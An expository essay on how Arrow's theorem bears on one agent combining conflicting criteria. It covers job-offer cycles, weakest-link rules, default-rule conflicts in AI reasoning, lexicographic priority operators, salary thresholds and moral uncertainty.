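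The point system ranks the three offers in the original cycle as equally good, while the core leaves them unranked. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* argues that this difference can affect what happens next. Judging the offers equally good may justify choosing at random, whereas having no judgment about how they compare may be a reason to think further.

### Reversing the weakest link

A rule can do more if it also uses the strength of each comparison. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) quotes Condorcet's proposal to keep the two largest majorities when three form a cycle. Suppose that, of nine criteria, four rank the offers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Keeping the two largest majorities gives the complete ranking A, B, C, which reverses the weakest comparison, C over A. The voting method Ranked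 Pairs extends this idea to more options. It goes through the comparisons from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

This rule gives up more of independence than the core does. If the two criteria that ranked the offers B, C, A switch to C, B, A, then C beats both of the others by 5 to 4, and the rule ranks C above A instead of A above C, even though no criterion has changed its ranking of the two. The core would leave A and C unranked before the switch and rank C above A after it. Ding and colleagues study a compromise called Split Cycle, which discards the weakest link of each cycle instead of reversing it. Before the switch, it keeps A over B and B over C but leaves A and C unranked, so the result has no cycle but isn't transitive.

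An observer could measure the strength of each preference by how often the person makes that choice, without using criteria. For Tversky's student with the cycle of five gambles, the weakest link was the preference for the first gamble over the second, at 75%, and the next weakest was at 80%. Reversing the weakest link would put the second gamble at the top and the first at the bottom. This ranking follows the data, but it is a drastic conclusion to draw from a difference of five percentage points, or one choice in 20.

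When the weakest links are equally strong, the rule needs a tie-breaker. *The River Method* (2025) notes that such ties are rare with many voters. But when three criteria each strictly rank three options, every majority in a cycle is two to one, so the weakest links always tie. The tie-breaker could be a fixed order of the comparisons, but *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) points out that this can favour some options in advance. The rule could instead keep only the comparisons that survive under every possible tie-breaker, but none do for the original job offers, so the result is empty, like the core's.

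As with May's marriage partners, reversing any single link in the job cycle gives the ranking by one criterion. A job seeker who uses pay to break cycles therefore gets the ranking by pay whenever the three criteria produce a cycle over three offers. Pay still isn't a dictator, because when there is no cycle, an offer that is better on both interest and location ranks above one that pays more.

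## Faust's divided mind: Arrow's theorem for one person

If Arrow's theorem about electorates also applies to a single person, it constrains an agent that goes back to its criteria to repair a cycle. The economist Ian Steedman and the mathematician Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to individuals in a 1986 essay, *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, quotes the complaint from Goethe's play that inspired the comparison: "Two souls, alas, do dwell within this breast".

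In Steedman and Krause's model, a person has several aspects, each with its own ranking of the options. An aspect corresponds to a criterion, and Faust's two souls are the smallest case. The person can take only one job or marry one partner, so the rankings have to yield a single decision. According to Vienneau, Krause later called an agent's method of choosing based on such rankings the agent's "character". Two people with the same two souls can therefore differ in character, and Arrow's theorem limits which characters are possible.

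*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses a similar model to explain how people act on the norms they have absorbed. It takes two kinds of divided person from Steedman and Krause. The fanatic obeys the same aspect in every situation, so that aspect is a dictator in Arrow's terms. The other kind hesitates or vacillates until time runs out and forces an irreversible choice. Many people, on this account, instead compromise or follow different influences in different situations, as a politician may try to please one constituency on taxes and another on schools.

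Steedman and Krause criticise a standard assumption of decision theory, which Lock (1988) summarises in *The divided self* as the idea that a "single, complete transitive preference ordering" can represent a person. If every soul can be consistent while the person is not, theorists can't take such an ordering for granted. Lock thinks their criticism is better worked out than his own but less radical. His own draws on Freud, for whom one part of the mind can deceive another, whereas the argument from Arrow's theorem requires only that the parts disagree.

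Applying Arrow's theorem to one person doesn't require literal souls either. In a chapter of *Individual and Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (Binder, Codognato and colleagues, 2015), the economists Ritxar Arlegi and Miriam Teschl report George Loewenstein's complaint that models with multiple selves are only metaphors. They add that people can punish and control one another in ways that selves cannot. This is a serious objection to theories in which selves bargain or fight. But Arrow's theorem involves no bargaining, and three job offers can be ranked by pay and by location without treating either criterion as a self.

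### The proof for two criteria

Without location, pay ranks the three job offers A, B, C and interest ranks them B, C, A. Suppose a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, and always gives a complete and transitive overall ranking. Both criteria rank B above C, so by unanimity the overall ranking does too. It must also compare A with B, which leaves two cases.

In the first case, A ranks at least as high as B overall. Since B ranks above C, A must also rank above C by transitivity. Only pay favours A over C, so by independence A must rank above C overall in every other profile where pay favours A and interest favours C, wherever B stands in the pay and interest rankings.

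In the second case, the overall ranking puts B above A, though only interest favours B. By independence, B then ranks above A in every profile where interest favours B and pay favours A.

An even-handed agent cannot avoid both cases by calling A and B equally good on the grounds that each is better on one criterion. A tie falls under the first case, so the agent still ranks A above C on pay alone, even though A and C are also each better on one criterion.

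It remains to show that a criterion that wins one comparison against opposition wins all of them. Suppose pay has won A over C. Consider a profile in which pay ranks the offers A, C, B, while interest ranks C first and the other two in any order. The result ranks A above C, because pay has won that comparison, and C above B, by unanimity, so it ranks A above B. This holds whether interest ranks A above B, below B or level with B, so by independence the result ranks A above B in every profile where pay does.

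That step replaced C, the losing offer, with B. A similar step replaces the winning offer. Between them, the two steps reach every comparison:

| Pay already wins | Ranking by pay | Ranking by interest | Unanimity gives | Pay therefore wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | A, C, B | C first, the others in any order | C over B | A over B |
| A over C | B, A, C | A last, the others in any order | B over A | B over C |
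| A over B | A, B, C | B first, the others in any order | B over C | A over C |
| A over B | C, A, B | A last, the others in any order | C over A | C over B |
| B over C | B, C, A | C first, the others in any order | C over A | B over A |
| B over A | C, B, A | B last, the others in any order | C over B | C over A |

The third row returns to A over C, where the argument started, because pay had so far decided that comparison only when interest ranked C over A. The row extends the result to profiles in which interest ranks A and C equally. Pay now decides all six comparisons, so it is a dictator. In the second case, the same steps with the criteria exchanged make interest the dictator. If there are more than three offers, the steps can bring in the others one at a time.

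*Dictatorial profiles* (2026) gives the theorem for strict rankings as an equation: the rules that satisfy both unanimity and independence are exactly the dictatorships. With two criteria, three offers and no ties, there are 36 profiles and six possible results for each, which makes about 10²⁸ rules. Only two satisfy both conditions. One always returns the ranking by pay, and the other the ranking by interest.

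### More criteria, and the profiles the proof needs

With more than two criteria, the proof considers groups of criteria instead of single ones. A group is decisive if the overall ranking places one option above another whenever every criterion in the group does, however the other criteria rank the two. The group of all the criteria is decisive by unanimity.

Any decisive group with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the offers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and every criterion outside the group ranks them C, A, B. With one criterion in each part and one outside the group, this is the job seeker's original profile. The whole group ranks B above C, so the result does too. If the result puts A at least level with B, it also puts A above C, which only the first part favours. Otherwise it puts B above A, which only the second part favours.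 By the steps in the table, that part is then decisive for every pair. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive criterion, which is the dictator. The theorem assumes a finite number of criteria because with infinitely many the splitting might never end.

The same reasoning rules out dividing the comparisons among the criteria. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday. The person's health-conscious side prefers a beach to the mountains, the adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and the intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. If each side settles the one comparison it cares about, the person's preferences form a cycle, even without majority voting. A cycle can still arise if one criterion settles two of the three comparisons. If pay settles A against B and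 interest settles the rest, the profile at the start of the proof produces a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

Each step of the proof also relies on unrestricted domain, because it uses a profile that the agent may never meet. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, Constanze Binder (2019) studies people with several identities, each of which ranks their options, and gives two reasons for requiring a procedure to work for all profiles. The first is that different people have different identities, and a general account should cover them all. The second is that starting from the most permissive case and restricting it step by step makes it easier to see where the difficulty lies. Neither reason shows that a particular person could have had every profile, and the philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a person's values aren't free to rank things differently.

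### Is one person better placed than a society?

The comparison between persons and societies is older than Arrow's theorem. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, traces it to Plato's *Republic*, which likens the organisation of the soul to that of the state. Among economists, May had treated the cycles among his 62 students as a problem of aggregation within one person as early as 1954. Roff (1977), in *Irrational individuals and collective intransitivity*, adapted Arrow's theorem to set out minimal conditions under which any individual risks a cyclic ordering, however that individual combines the criteria. Roff then calculated, assuming that all rankings are equally likely, that the presence of people with cyclic preferences makes cycles in majority voting significantly more likely. A society's cycles can therefore come from the voters' own preferences as well as from the way it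 counts votes.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenges the common belief that individuals are the easy case. The reasoning behind this belief is that a person's choices reflect their values, and if those choices also satisfy certain consistency axioms, an observer can describe the person as maximising expected utility. The utility scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. There is then a single way to measure what any rational individual values and to explain what they do.

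Arrow's theorem challenges the step in the chain that invokes the axioms. Transitivity is one of those axioms, and a person who combines several criteria is no more guaranteed to satisfy it than a committee is. The utility scale can't supply the missing consistency or explain how conflicting criteria produced it, because an observer constructs the scale from preferences that are already consistent.

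The problem is in one respect worse for one person than for an electorate, because the demand for a consistent ranking is harder to dismiss. The economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow that a society isn't an entity with values of its own, so there is no reason to expect it to be rationally consistent. Levi disagrees, since people routinely criticise firms and governments for deciding unintelligently given their aims. But even someone who accepts Buchanan's objection has to grant that the job seeker is an agent.

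The natural reply to Kavka is that a person can weigh criteria against one another. A society may have no way of telling whether one citizen's gain outweighs another's loss, but the job seeker can ask whether more interesting work is worth a $5,000 pay cut. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the answer, because the rules it covers take only rankings as inputs. As the economist Martin Osborne notes, options can be ranked by total value once differences in value are comparable.

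Economists often build this reply into their models by assuming that a rational agent weights its concerns and trades them off to reach a preference "all things considered". Arlegi and Teschl, following the choice theorist Nick Baigent, object that such a preference may not exist. Someone choosing between jobs in several places may care about their family's happiness and the variety of leisure activities, but be unable to rank all the places on either criterion. Weights can't help if these rankings are incomplete. Arlegi and Teschl compare starting from a ready-made utility function to throwing a dart and then drawing the dartboard around it.

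They also describe an experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues in which business students considered job offers, some with fairer procedures and others with higher salaries. Students who evaluated the offers one at a time tended to choose the fairer jobs, while those who saw them in pairs tended to choose the better-paid ones. A student with a fixed exchange rate between fairness and money should have chosen the same way in both conditions. The weighing therefore seems to depend at least partly on how the options are presented.

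*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* goes further and denies that the influences on a person share any common scale. One of its examples is a person who belongs to both a group that forbids alcohol and a whisky club that encourages smoky varieties. The first group is indifferent between brands of scotch, while the club cares a great deal about them. The example is weaker than it looks, because the person could consistently rank abstinence first, smoky whisky second and other whisky third. That ranking doesn't require a common scale, but it does let the ban on alcohol override the club's preferences.

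The reply to Kavka works for people who have settled how much of one thing they would give up for another, because they have information that Arrow's theorem leaves out. But some people may lack this information for some or all pairs of criteria, and those who do are in much the same position as Arrow's society.

### Choosing without resolving the conflict

Levi thinks an agent in this position can do without the ranking. Arrow requires the options to be ranked before a rational choice is possible, and Levi points out that most decision theorists and moral philosophers require the same of individuals. When principles conflict, they look for a higher principle to settle the matter. Levi holds that a rational agent may decide while the conflict is unresolved. He uses Sartre's example of a son torn between loyalty to his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre thinks the son resolves the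 conflict by deciding, but on Levi's view the son can join without believing that joining is best, all things considered.

His more detailed example is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised to challenge expected utility theory. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million for certain, and option B offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C offers an 11% chance of $1 million, and option D offers a 10% chance of $5 million. Many sensible people choose A over B and D over C. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because A is better than B only if the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times the step from $1 million to $5 million, and D is better than C only if it's worth less than ten times as much.

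Levi suggests that people who choose A and D may have no settled view about that ratio. Expected utility then does not settle either choice, so they turn to something else, such as the worst possible outcome. A's worst outcome is $1 million and B's is nothing, which favours A. C and D can both pay nothing, but D's next-worst payoff is higher. On this account, they have not contradicted themselves, because they chose A and D without preferring either all things considered.

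Levi applies the same idea to Arrow's theorem. The condition against dictatorship stops the agent from adopting the ranking of one criterion, and the other conditions stop it from adopting anything else. Together they rule out any general resolution of the conflict, so Arrow's requirement that there be one leads to a contradiction. A job seeker who follows Levi could sign for A or B without claiming that it's the better offer. If only pay and interest matter, they could still reject C, because B is better on both.

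Levi doesn't think this disposes of the theorem. He would let an agent leave some conflicts open, but he considers it "quite another thing" to impose conditions that stop it from ever resolving any. He would sometimes allow comparisons between the values of different citizens, and accepts that a dictatorial rule may be justified for certain kinds of decision. But he thinks that society often has no justification for either, and that it should then not maximise any ranking.

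### An incompatibility or a pressure?

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents Arrow's theorem as a characterisation of dictatorship, since dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy unanimity and independence and give a consistent result. Roff instead concludes that there is a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko observe that most proofs conclude that there is a dictator, but that the two versions are logically equivalent. The theorem shows only that an agent can't meet five demands at once, and giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

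| What the agent gives up | How it might choose |
|---|---|
| Absence of a dictator | It follows the ranking by pay in every decision |
| Independence | It adds up points, as in the Borda count |
| Unanimity | It keeps to alphabetical order, whatever the criteria favour |
| Unrestricted domain | It avoids decisions in which the criteria conflict in certain ways |
| A consistent ranking | It vacillates, leaves options unranked or accepts a cycle |

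Steedman and Krause's fanatic is in the first row, and their vacillating person is in the last. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* suggests something similar to the fourth row. A person might let a coalition of mostly compatible influences govern and avoid situations that would divide it, as a governing party tries to keep divisive issues from coming to a vote.

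The theorem gives no reason to expect one row rather than another. The proof can suggest otherwise because it shows a criterion winning one comparison and then the rest, but that is only the order of the reasoning. A rule that satisfies the conditions has the same dictator from the start. Under a rule that doesn't, winning one comparison need not lead to winning others. For example, under the Borda count, B finishes ahead of A in the profile that opened the proof, although only interest favours B, but B falls behind A if pay ranks the offers A, C, B and interest ranks them B, A, C.

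An agent would be pushed toward dictatorship only if something blocked the other ways of removing cycles. Losing money to a dean who exploits cycles gives it a motive to become consistent, but the Borda count would stop the losses just as well as letting one criterion dominate. However, an agent that can consider only two options at a time, and keeps no record of where the others stood, has to satisfy independence. If it also ranks every pair, never overrides unanimous criteria and can face any profile, then removing every possible cycle must leave it with a dictator. The pressure in this case comes from the penalty for cycles combined with the limits on how the agent compares options, and either more memory or a narrower range of decisions would relieve it.

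Even such an agent might not have one criterion that dominates in every setting. If it used one rule at work and another at home, the theorem would apply to each rule separately, so pay could be the dictator in one setting and interest in the other.

*A theory of appropriateness* predicts that people will give up independence, citing experiments in which adding an irrelevant option reverses a preference. Those experiments change the options, whereas Arrow's condition concerns changes in the rankings, so they are at best indirect evidence about it. Arlegi and Teschl describe a different pattern, which Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in people with two competing goals. A diner who has had a tasty but unhealthy steak tends to choose fruit salad for dessert, while one who has had a healthy but dull pasta dish tends to choose chocolate cake. Neither taste nor health dominates the meal, and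 these choices need not violate any of Arrow's conditions, since the diner may have a consistent ranking of whole meals that puts mixed ones at the top.

Letting one consideration rule doesn't guarantee consistency either. Arlegi and Teschl discuss a person who wants as much cake as possible but always obeys a norm against taking the single largest slice. This person takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No ranking of slices fits both choices, even though the norm always has priority. A dictator in Arrow's sense produces a consistent ranking only because Arrow's criteria are consistent rankings, whereas a norm about the largest slice available is not a ranking.

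Arrow's theorem doesn't give an agent a reason to let any particular criterion rule. Levi insists that the need to decide doesn't "mandate or even excuse" resolving a conflict without justification. A job seeker with debts may have good reason to put pay first, but the theorem adds nothing to that reason, because its proof works equally well with interest in the work as the dictator.

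## Conflicting default rules: putting the criteria in order of priority

A job seeker who puts pay first because of debts is using a method that computer scientists have also proposed for programs that reason with incomplete information. These programs use default rules, each of which supports a conclusion unless there is evidence against it. In the standard example of a conflict, one rule is that Quakers are typically pacifists and another is that Republicans typically are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the rules support opposite conclusions about him. Many programs resolve conflicts by applying the more specific rule, so a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. But neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other, so specificity can't settle this conflict.

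*Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (Doyle and Wellman, 1991) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no single general method can settle every such conflict rationally, unless one of the criteria is already a complete theory of which conclusions to draw.

### How a default rule becomes a ranking

Doyle and Wellman treat each rule as a criterion that ranks the program's possible states of belief. The program accepts whatever holds in all the highest-ranked states. If it starts with the facts that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, the two rules rank its possible beliefs about whether he was a pacifist as follows.

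| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quakers are typically pacifists | He was a pacifist | He was not | No opinion |
| Republicans are typically not pacifists | He was not a pacifist | He was | No opinion |

Having no opinion comes last because it violates the default rule, which requires its conclusion unless the program already believes the opposite. If the combined ranking tied the two definite opinions for first place, the program would draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

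Broader standards of reasoning can also serve as criteria, and they conflict too. Suppose a program has to predict whether the New York Mets will win a home game with two particular players. The most specific evidence is the team's record in home games with both players, but that record may contain too few games to be reliable. Preferring specific evidence then conflicts with preferring reliable evidence.

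Default rules can cause Arrow's problem even though each rule sorts belief states into only three levels. Doyle and Wellman show this by constructing six rules that rank the same three states in all six possible strict orders.

Doyle and Wellman's conditions resemble Arrow's, but allow criteria to leave some options uncompared. The method must return a transitive preference for every profile of transitive preferences, complete or not. Independence is unchanged. Unanimity is stronger. If at least one criterion ranks A above B and none ranks B above A, the result must rank A above B. The result may leave two options uncompared only if every criterion does. No criterion may be a dictator. They defend this last condition on the grounds that, in the current state of research, every known criterion covers only some of the relevant considerations, so each should give way to enough opposition from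 the others.

No method satisfies all these conditions. When every criterion compares all the options, this is Arrow's theorem, and any method that meets the other conditions must have a dictator, a criterion whose preferences always prevail. To deserve this role, a criterion would have to be right in every conflict, which would make it a complete theory by itself. Nobody had such a theory, and Doyle and Wellman didn't expect anyone to find one.

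### The ways out and their costs

A program could avoid the theorem's result by using numbers instead of rankings. It would need measures of how strongly each criterion favours one state over another, and of how those strengths compare between criteria. Strengths within each criterion don't help on their own, and comparisons between criteria alone allow only rules that are almost dictatorial. With both, the program can add up weighted scores. But someone has to supply a number for every state of belief, and Doyle and Wellman think people often lack the intuitions to do this. They accept that a program might learn useful numbers from experience, and that the restriction to rankings is harder to defend for systems such as neural networks, which already use numbers.

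The program could also leave conflicts unresolved. This does little harm in Nixon's case, but the hungry donkey that Doyle and Wellman describe would starve if it waited for its criteria to agree. It prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, and it has to choose between nearby hay and distant apples.

Giving up transitivity would let the program take a majority vote among its rules. But if three states form a cycle at the top, each ranks below another, so no state is highest-ranked. Every statement is then trivially true in "all the highest-ranked states", so the program accepts contradictions.

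If the program gives up independence, a false ranking can sometimes produce a better result for a criterion than its true ranking would. The criterion's ranking then no longer describes its real influence on the result. This problem is serious when the criteria are sub-agents or human experts who might misreport their views, but it seems minor when they are fixed rules.

Another idea is to give different criteria authority over different questions. Doyle and Wellman cite a result by the economist Amartya Sen that rules this out even without assuming independence. Suppose one criterion alone settles the ranking of A and B, placing A higher, and another alone settles the ranking of C and D, placing C higher. If every criterion also ranks B above C and D above A, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is a cycle.

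Asking only for the best states instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because the choices a method makes from different sets of states imply a ranking, and similar proofs apply to it. Doyle and Wellman conclude that we can't expect programs to do much better than follow a fixed order of priority among their criteria.

### Priority operators

*Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, 2002) studies such orders in a general form. A priority operator combines the criteria's rankings into one, using an ordering of the criteria that may leave some unranked relative to each other. Girard restates the definition in *Modal logic for belief and preference change* (2008). If each criterion appears once, the operator ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every criterion either ranks A at least as high as B or has some criterion above it that ranks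 A strictly higher than B. A strict preference can therefore override any lower criterion that disagrees with it.

In the job example, the offers rank A, B, C by pay and B, C, A by interest. If pay has priority, it overrides interest where the two conflict, so A ranks above both B and C. B ranks above C on both criteria, so the final ranking is A, B, C.

If neither pay nor interest has priority, neither can override the other, and only the preference for B over C remains. The priority order can also be partial. Suppose pay has priority over both interest and location, but neither of those has priority over the other. Suppose also that A and B pay the same and C pays less. Interest favours B over A and location favours A over B, so the operator leaves A and B unranked and puts both above C.

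Andréka and her colleagues show that two operations can build every such arrangement of finitely many criteria. The operation they call "but" gives one criterion priority over another, and the one they call "on the other hand" combines two criteria without giving either priority.

### Why the conditions lead to priorities

Andréka and colleagues prove that this kind of lexicographic combination is the only one that satisfies conditions similar to Arrow's. When all the criteria give complete rankings, applying Arrow's theorem repeatedly shows why. By the theorem, one criterion, say pay, is a dictator. In profiles where all the offers pay the same, the ranking must depend on the remaining criteria under the same conditions, so one of them, say interest, is a dictator there. By independence, interest also determines the ranking of any two offers that pay the same, whatever the other offers pay.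 Repeating the argument puts all the criteria in order of priority.

This argument needs the stronger form of unanimity. Under Arrow's version, a rule could rank jobs by pay and then, among those that pay the same, put the duller one first. Whenever every criterion strictly favours one offer, that offer still wins because it pays more. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, point out that many rules count as dictatorial because the definition covers only the dictator's strict preferences. Doyle and Wellman's formal definition makes the dictator's ties binding as well. That can't be right, because the lexicographic rule would then have no dictator and would be a counterexample to their theorem.

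*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) gives a short proof for two criteria that may leave some options uncompared. The proof uses five conditions and is based on an analysis close to that of Andréka and colleagues.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permutation invariance | The names of the options make no difference |
| Locality | The same as independence |
| Abstentions | If one criterion ranks two options as equal, the other criterion decides |
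| Closed agenda | The result for two options always matches at least one criterion |
| Overruling | If one criterion ever prevails over the other in a disagreement, it always does |

Each of the two criteria, pay and interest, can rank A above B, rank B above A, rank them as equal or not compare them, which makes 16 combinations. *Closed agenda* settles the cases in which the criteria agree, and *abstentions* settles those in which either criterion ranks the options as equal. Six combinations remain. In one of them, pay ranks A above B and interest ranks B above A. The result must match one of the two criteria. If it matches pay, *overruling* makes pay prevail in the other five combinations as well.

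The overruling condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the note concedes that it "goes against the spirit of democracy". The argument from Arrow's theorem is better evidence that priorities are unavoidable, because there transitivity extends a criterion's authority from one comparison to the next without this being assumed. The note also shows that a second rule qualifies if closed agenda is replaced by unanimity and a condition that a criterion that moves closer to the outcome never changes it. That rule ranks A at least as high as B only when both criteria do, so it leaves every direct conflict unresolved.

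### Ties and missing comparisons

Under a priority operator, a lower criterion can decide between two options that tie on a higher one, but not between options that can't be compared on the higher one. If pay comes first and employer B hasn't stated a salary, B can't be compared with A or C on pay, so the final ordering doesn't rank B against them either.

Letting interest decide between offers that pay can't compare can create a cycle. Suppose pay ranks A above C but can't compare B with either, while interest ranks C first, B second and A third. Interest would then put C above B and B above A, while pay would put A above C.

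The same example can be extended to show that Doyle and Wellman's conditions of transitivity, unanimity and independence contradict one another when criteria are incomplete. Interest ranks C above B and B above A, and pay doesn't rank either pair the other way. Their strong form of unanimity therefore requires both rankings, and transitivity puts C above A. Now suppose that pay ranks the offers A, B, C, while interest ranks C above A but doesn't rank B against either. By the same reasoning, A must rank above C. Yet in both cases pay ranks A above C and interest ranks C above A, so independence requires the same verdict on A and C. Doyle and Wellman say that the three conditions lead to a dictator wherever the method resolves conflicts, but with incomplete criteria even a dictatorship can't satisfy them.

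### How much does the first criterion dominate?

The first criterion in a priority order is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it decides fewer comparisons when more options tie on it. With ten job offers at ten different salaries, pay decides all 45 comparisons. If the job seeker instead sorts the offers into five salary bands of two offers each, pay decides 40 comparisons and leaves 5 to the other criteria. With two bands of five offers each, it decides 25 and leaves 20.

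A single default rule usually leaves far more comparisons undecided. If the rule about Quakers comes first, it settles whether Nixon was a pacifist, but it ranks two states of belief as equal if they differ only on whether he liked football. In a program with a hundred ranked rules, most of the rules could therefore decide something, even though the top one is technically a dictator.

Doyle and Wellman object that when a high-ranking criterion favors one option over another, no number of lower-ranking criteria can override it, even if they all favor the other. So no order of priority can reproduce majority rule among three criteria, even when there are only two options.

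### Thresholds bring cycles back

A job seeker might want to give interest more influence by ignoring small differences in pay. Suppose job A pays $64,000, B pays $62,000 and C pays $60,000, while C is the most interesting, followed by B and then A. Pay still comes first, but differences below a threshold count as ties.

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | A, B, C |
| $3,000 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
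| $5,000 | C, B, A |

Pay decides all three comparisons with the lowest threshold and none with the highest. With a threshold of $3,000, pay decides only the comparison with a $4,000 difference, and interest decides the two with a $2,000 difference, which produces a cycle. The employer who ignored small differences in IQ had the same problem.

Priority orders avoid cycles only if each criterion's ties are transitive. Suppose the priority order ranks offer A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Without a threshold, A must pay at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, so A pays at least as much as C. If A pays more than C, it ranks above C. Otherwise all three offers pay the same, and the same argument applies to interest. A threshold breaks the argument because it makes ties in pay intransitive.

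Some thresholds let interest affect the ranking without causing a cycle. If B paid $63,500, for example, a threshold of $3,000 would make only A and B tie, and the ranking would be B, A, C. But the job seeker can't know whether a threshold is safe before seeing the offers.

Pay with a threshold is a complete preference whose strict comparisons are transitive but whose ties are not. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* discusses rules that return preferences of this type. Allowing rules to return them is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but such preferences are hard to interpret, and an agent may need them as inputs when it combines preferences again. The job offers show why using them as inputs is risky, since pay with a threshold contains no strict cycle until the job seeker combines it with interest.

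Putting criteria with thresholds in order of priority does not, in general, prevent cycles. According to *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2012), this procedure can, with enough criteria, reproduce every pattern of choices between pairs, including cyclic ones, provided there aren't too many options. This holds even if each criterion only ranks good options above bad ones and doesn't compare either kind with neutral options.

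Fixed salary bands do prevent cycles, because two offers in the same band as a third are also in the same band as each other. But the boundaries are arbitrary. With the original salaries, $3,000 bands starting at $60,000 put B and C together below A, so the ranking is A, C, B. If the bands start at $59,000 instead, A and B are together above C, and the ranking becomes B, A, C, although no salary has changed. B now ranks above A even though A pays more, so pay itself is not a dictator, although pay band is.

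### Should some criteria always come first?

Priorities make most sense for values that an agent shouldn't trade away. Doyle and Wellman give the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to everyone in neighbourhoods they consider bad credit risks. Statistics may support the practice, but the law often prohibits it because it can discriminate against ethnic groups and hold back a neighbourhood's recovery. A program that added up scores would redline if the statistical advantage were large enough, whereas one that put the prohibition first never would. The second program could still use statistics to choose among the permitted lending policies, since they all tie on the prohibition. If its first criterion were instead the probability of discriminating, two policies would seldom tie exactly, so the credit statistics would seldom affect the choice.

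An agent may also put a criterion first because it is more reliable. *Evidence Logics with Relational Evidence* (Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman, 2017) describes a patient who asks an intern, a family doctor and an allergist to rank four possible diagnoses. If the patient trusts them equally, the lexicographic rule doesn't lead to the belief that the patient has an allergy, but it does if the allergist has the highest priority and the intern the lowest. Following the most credible moral theory relies on a similar idea.

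Greater reliability doesn't justify strict priority, though. Suppose there are two equally probable diagnoses, the allergist is right 80% of the time, and the other two doctors are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If both of them disagree with the allergist, there is about a 58% chance that they are right. The patient should then go against the most reliable doctor, which a strict order of priority doesn't allow.

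Strict priority also makes tiny differences decisive. If pay comes first and two jobs both pay $60,000, the more interesting one ranks higher, but paying one dollar more for the other reverses the ranking, however dull that job is. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) therefore uses a weakened form of continuity to describe such preferences. It requires a strict preference to hold under small enough changes only when the two options differ in every respect, so it doesn't apply to jobs with equal pay. Someone who cares about pay mainly because it lets them live comfortably has no reason to let one dollar outweigh everything else.

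Finally, people often put a new criterion at the top of the order because it is convenient. Doyle and Wellman discuss a puzzle in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. Loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, so these two defaults conflict over whether Fred survives. Researchers responded by adding criteria about causes or the order of events that override the existing ones. Such a criterion can give the right answer about Fred but conflict with older criteria in other cases. The program then follows the new criterion every time, though no one has considered whether it should.

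## Choosing under moral uncertainty: following one theory or counting ranks

A person unsure which moral theory is true can also set an order of priority by acting on the theory that seems most probable. Suppose a graduate has a free year and can spend it caring for a sick grandmother, teaching at a local school or working for a charity abroad. The graduate takes three moral theories seriously. Loyalty holds that people owe most to those closest to them, perfectionism that they should develop their talents, and utilitarianism that they should do the most good overall. The graduate's credence in a theory is how probable they think it is.

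| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 40% | Caring | Teaching | Charity work |
| Perfectionism | 35% | Teaching | Charity work | Caring |
| Utilitarianism | 25% | Charity work | Caring | Teaching |

The theories replace the criteria, and their rankings have the same pattern as the job seeker's. If the graduate compares two options at a time and adds up the credence in the theories that favor each, caring beats teaching by 65% to 35%, teaching beats charity work by 75% to 25%, and charity work beats caring by 60% to 40%.

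Pay and interest can both be important in choosing a job, but at most one of these moral theories is true. A job seeker who ignores interest therefore ignores something of value. A graduate who ignores two of the theories may be ignoring only false ones, but doesn't know which ones are false.

If every theory implied how much better one option is than another, on a scale they all shared, the graduate could weight those amounts by their credence in each theory and add them up. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) when it is possible, but it isn't always. For example, they say that on Kant's ethics murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which difference is larger.

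### My Favourite Theory

The simplest method that needs no such scale, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Under this method, the graduate should care for their grandmother. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014, partly because it never requires comparing amounts of value across theories. They also argued that it can't lead a person into a money pump unless the favourite theory itself does. A graduate who instead always chose the option most likely to be right would go round the cycle above if offered the options two at a time.

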